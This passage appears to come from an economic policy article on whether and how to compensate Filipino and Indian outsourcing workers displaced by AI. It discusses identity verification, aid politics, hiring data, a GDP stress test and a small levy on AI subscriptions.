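Paying people directly would also require checking who they are. World does this by scanning people's eyes, but Kenya suspended its sign-ups in 2023 over its handling of personal data, and the Philippine privacy regulator ordered it to stop collecting data in October 2025. The Philippine government already has social security records of the workers who would most need the money, so a donor could use those instead of eye scans.

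Politics may be the biggest obstacle to sharing AI profits across borders. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025, and Britain decided to cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. If AI also threatens office workers in Ohio, their senators will want the money spent there. Some senators are already proposing to penalise companies that send call-centre work abroad, and they are unlikely to vote for payments to foreign workers who lose those jobs.

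Critics can also question whether anyone owes the money. The Philippines did not compensate American call-centre workers who lost their jobs when companies moved the work to Manila, and few people would expect Colombia to pay if a client left the Philippines for a cheaper supplier there. Supporters of sharing have to explain why losing work to software creates a debt when losing it to a cheaper competitor does not. Their best answer is that a dismissed agent can move to another export industry if one company or country wins the work, but perhaps not if AI takes over office work in general.

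Evidence of harm is thin so far because the industries in India and the Philippines are still adding jobs. But Under Development, a newsletter about economic growth in poor countries, reports that hiring has slowed. The Philippine industry added 135,000 jobs in 2023, 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. India's top IT firms hired about 600,000 new graduates in the 2022 financial year and only about 120,000 in 2025, though part of that fall followed a pandemic hiring boom. A fund could not easily compensate graduates for jobs they were never offered, because it could not tell who would have been hired.

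Some argue that cheap access to AI is worth more to poor countries than compensation. The World Bank Group handbook *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets* (Graf, Nedayvoda and Smeets, 2026) cites mobile money, which let people use financial services without a bank branch. It adds that AI will need good local data and tools that work over slow connections. *Under Development* predicts that poorer countries will gain less from AI overall than rich ones.

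In the stress test, Philippine GDP ends up 4.3% smaller, a loss of about US$170 a year per person. As a rough calculation, the country as a whole would come out ahead if access to cheaper and better services were worth more than that to the average Filipino. That is plausible for a student with an AI tutor or a shop owner who uses AI to do the accounts. It is less likely for a farmer without a reliable internet connection, and the dismissed agent would need a much larger benefit to break even.

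The Philippines does not have to choose between the two, though. American clients will buy AI whether or not anyone compensates the Philippines, and Filipinos will be able to buy it too. The two would conflict only if funding the compensation made AI much more expensive. A 3% levy would add at most 60 US cents a month to a US$20 subscription, a quarter of the VAT the Philippines already charges.
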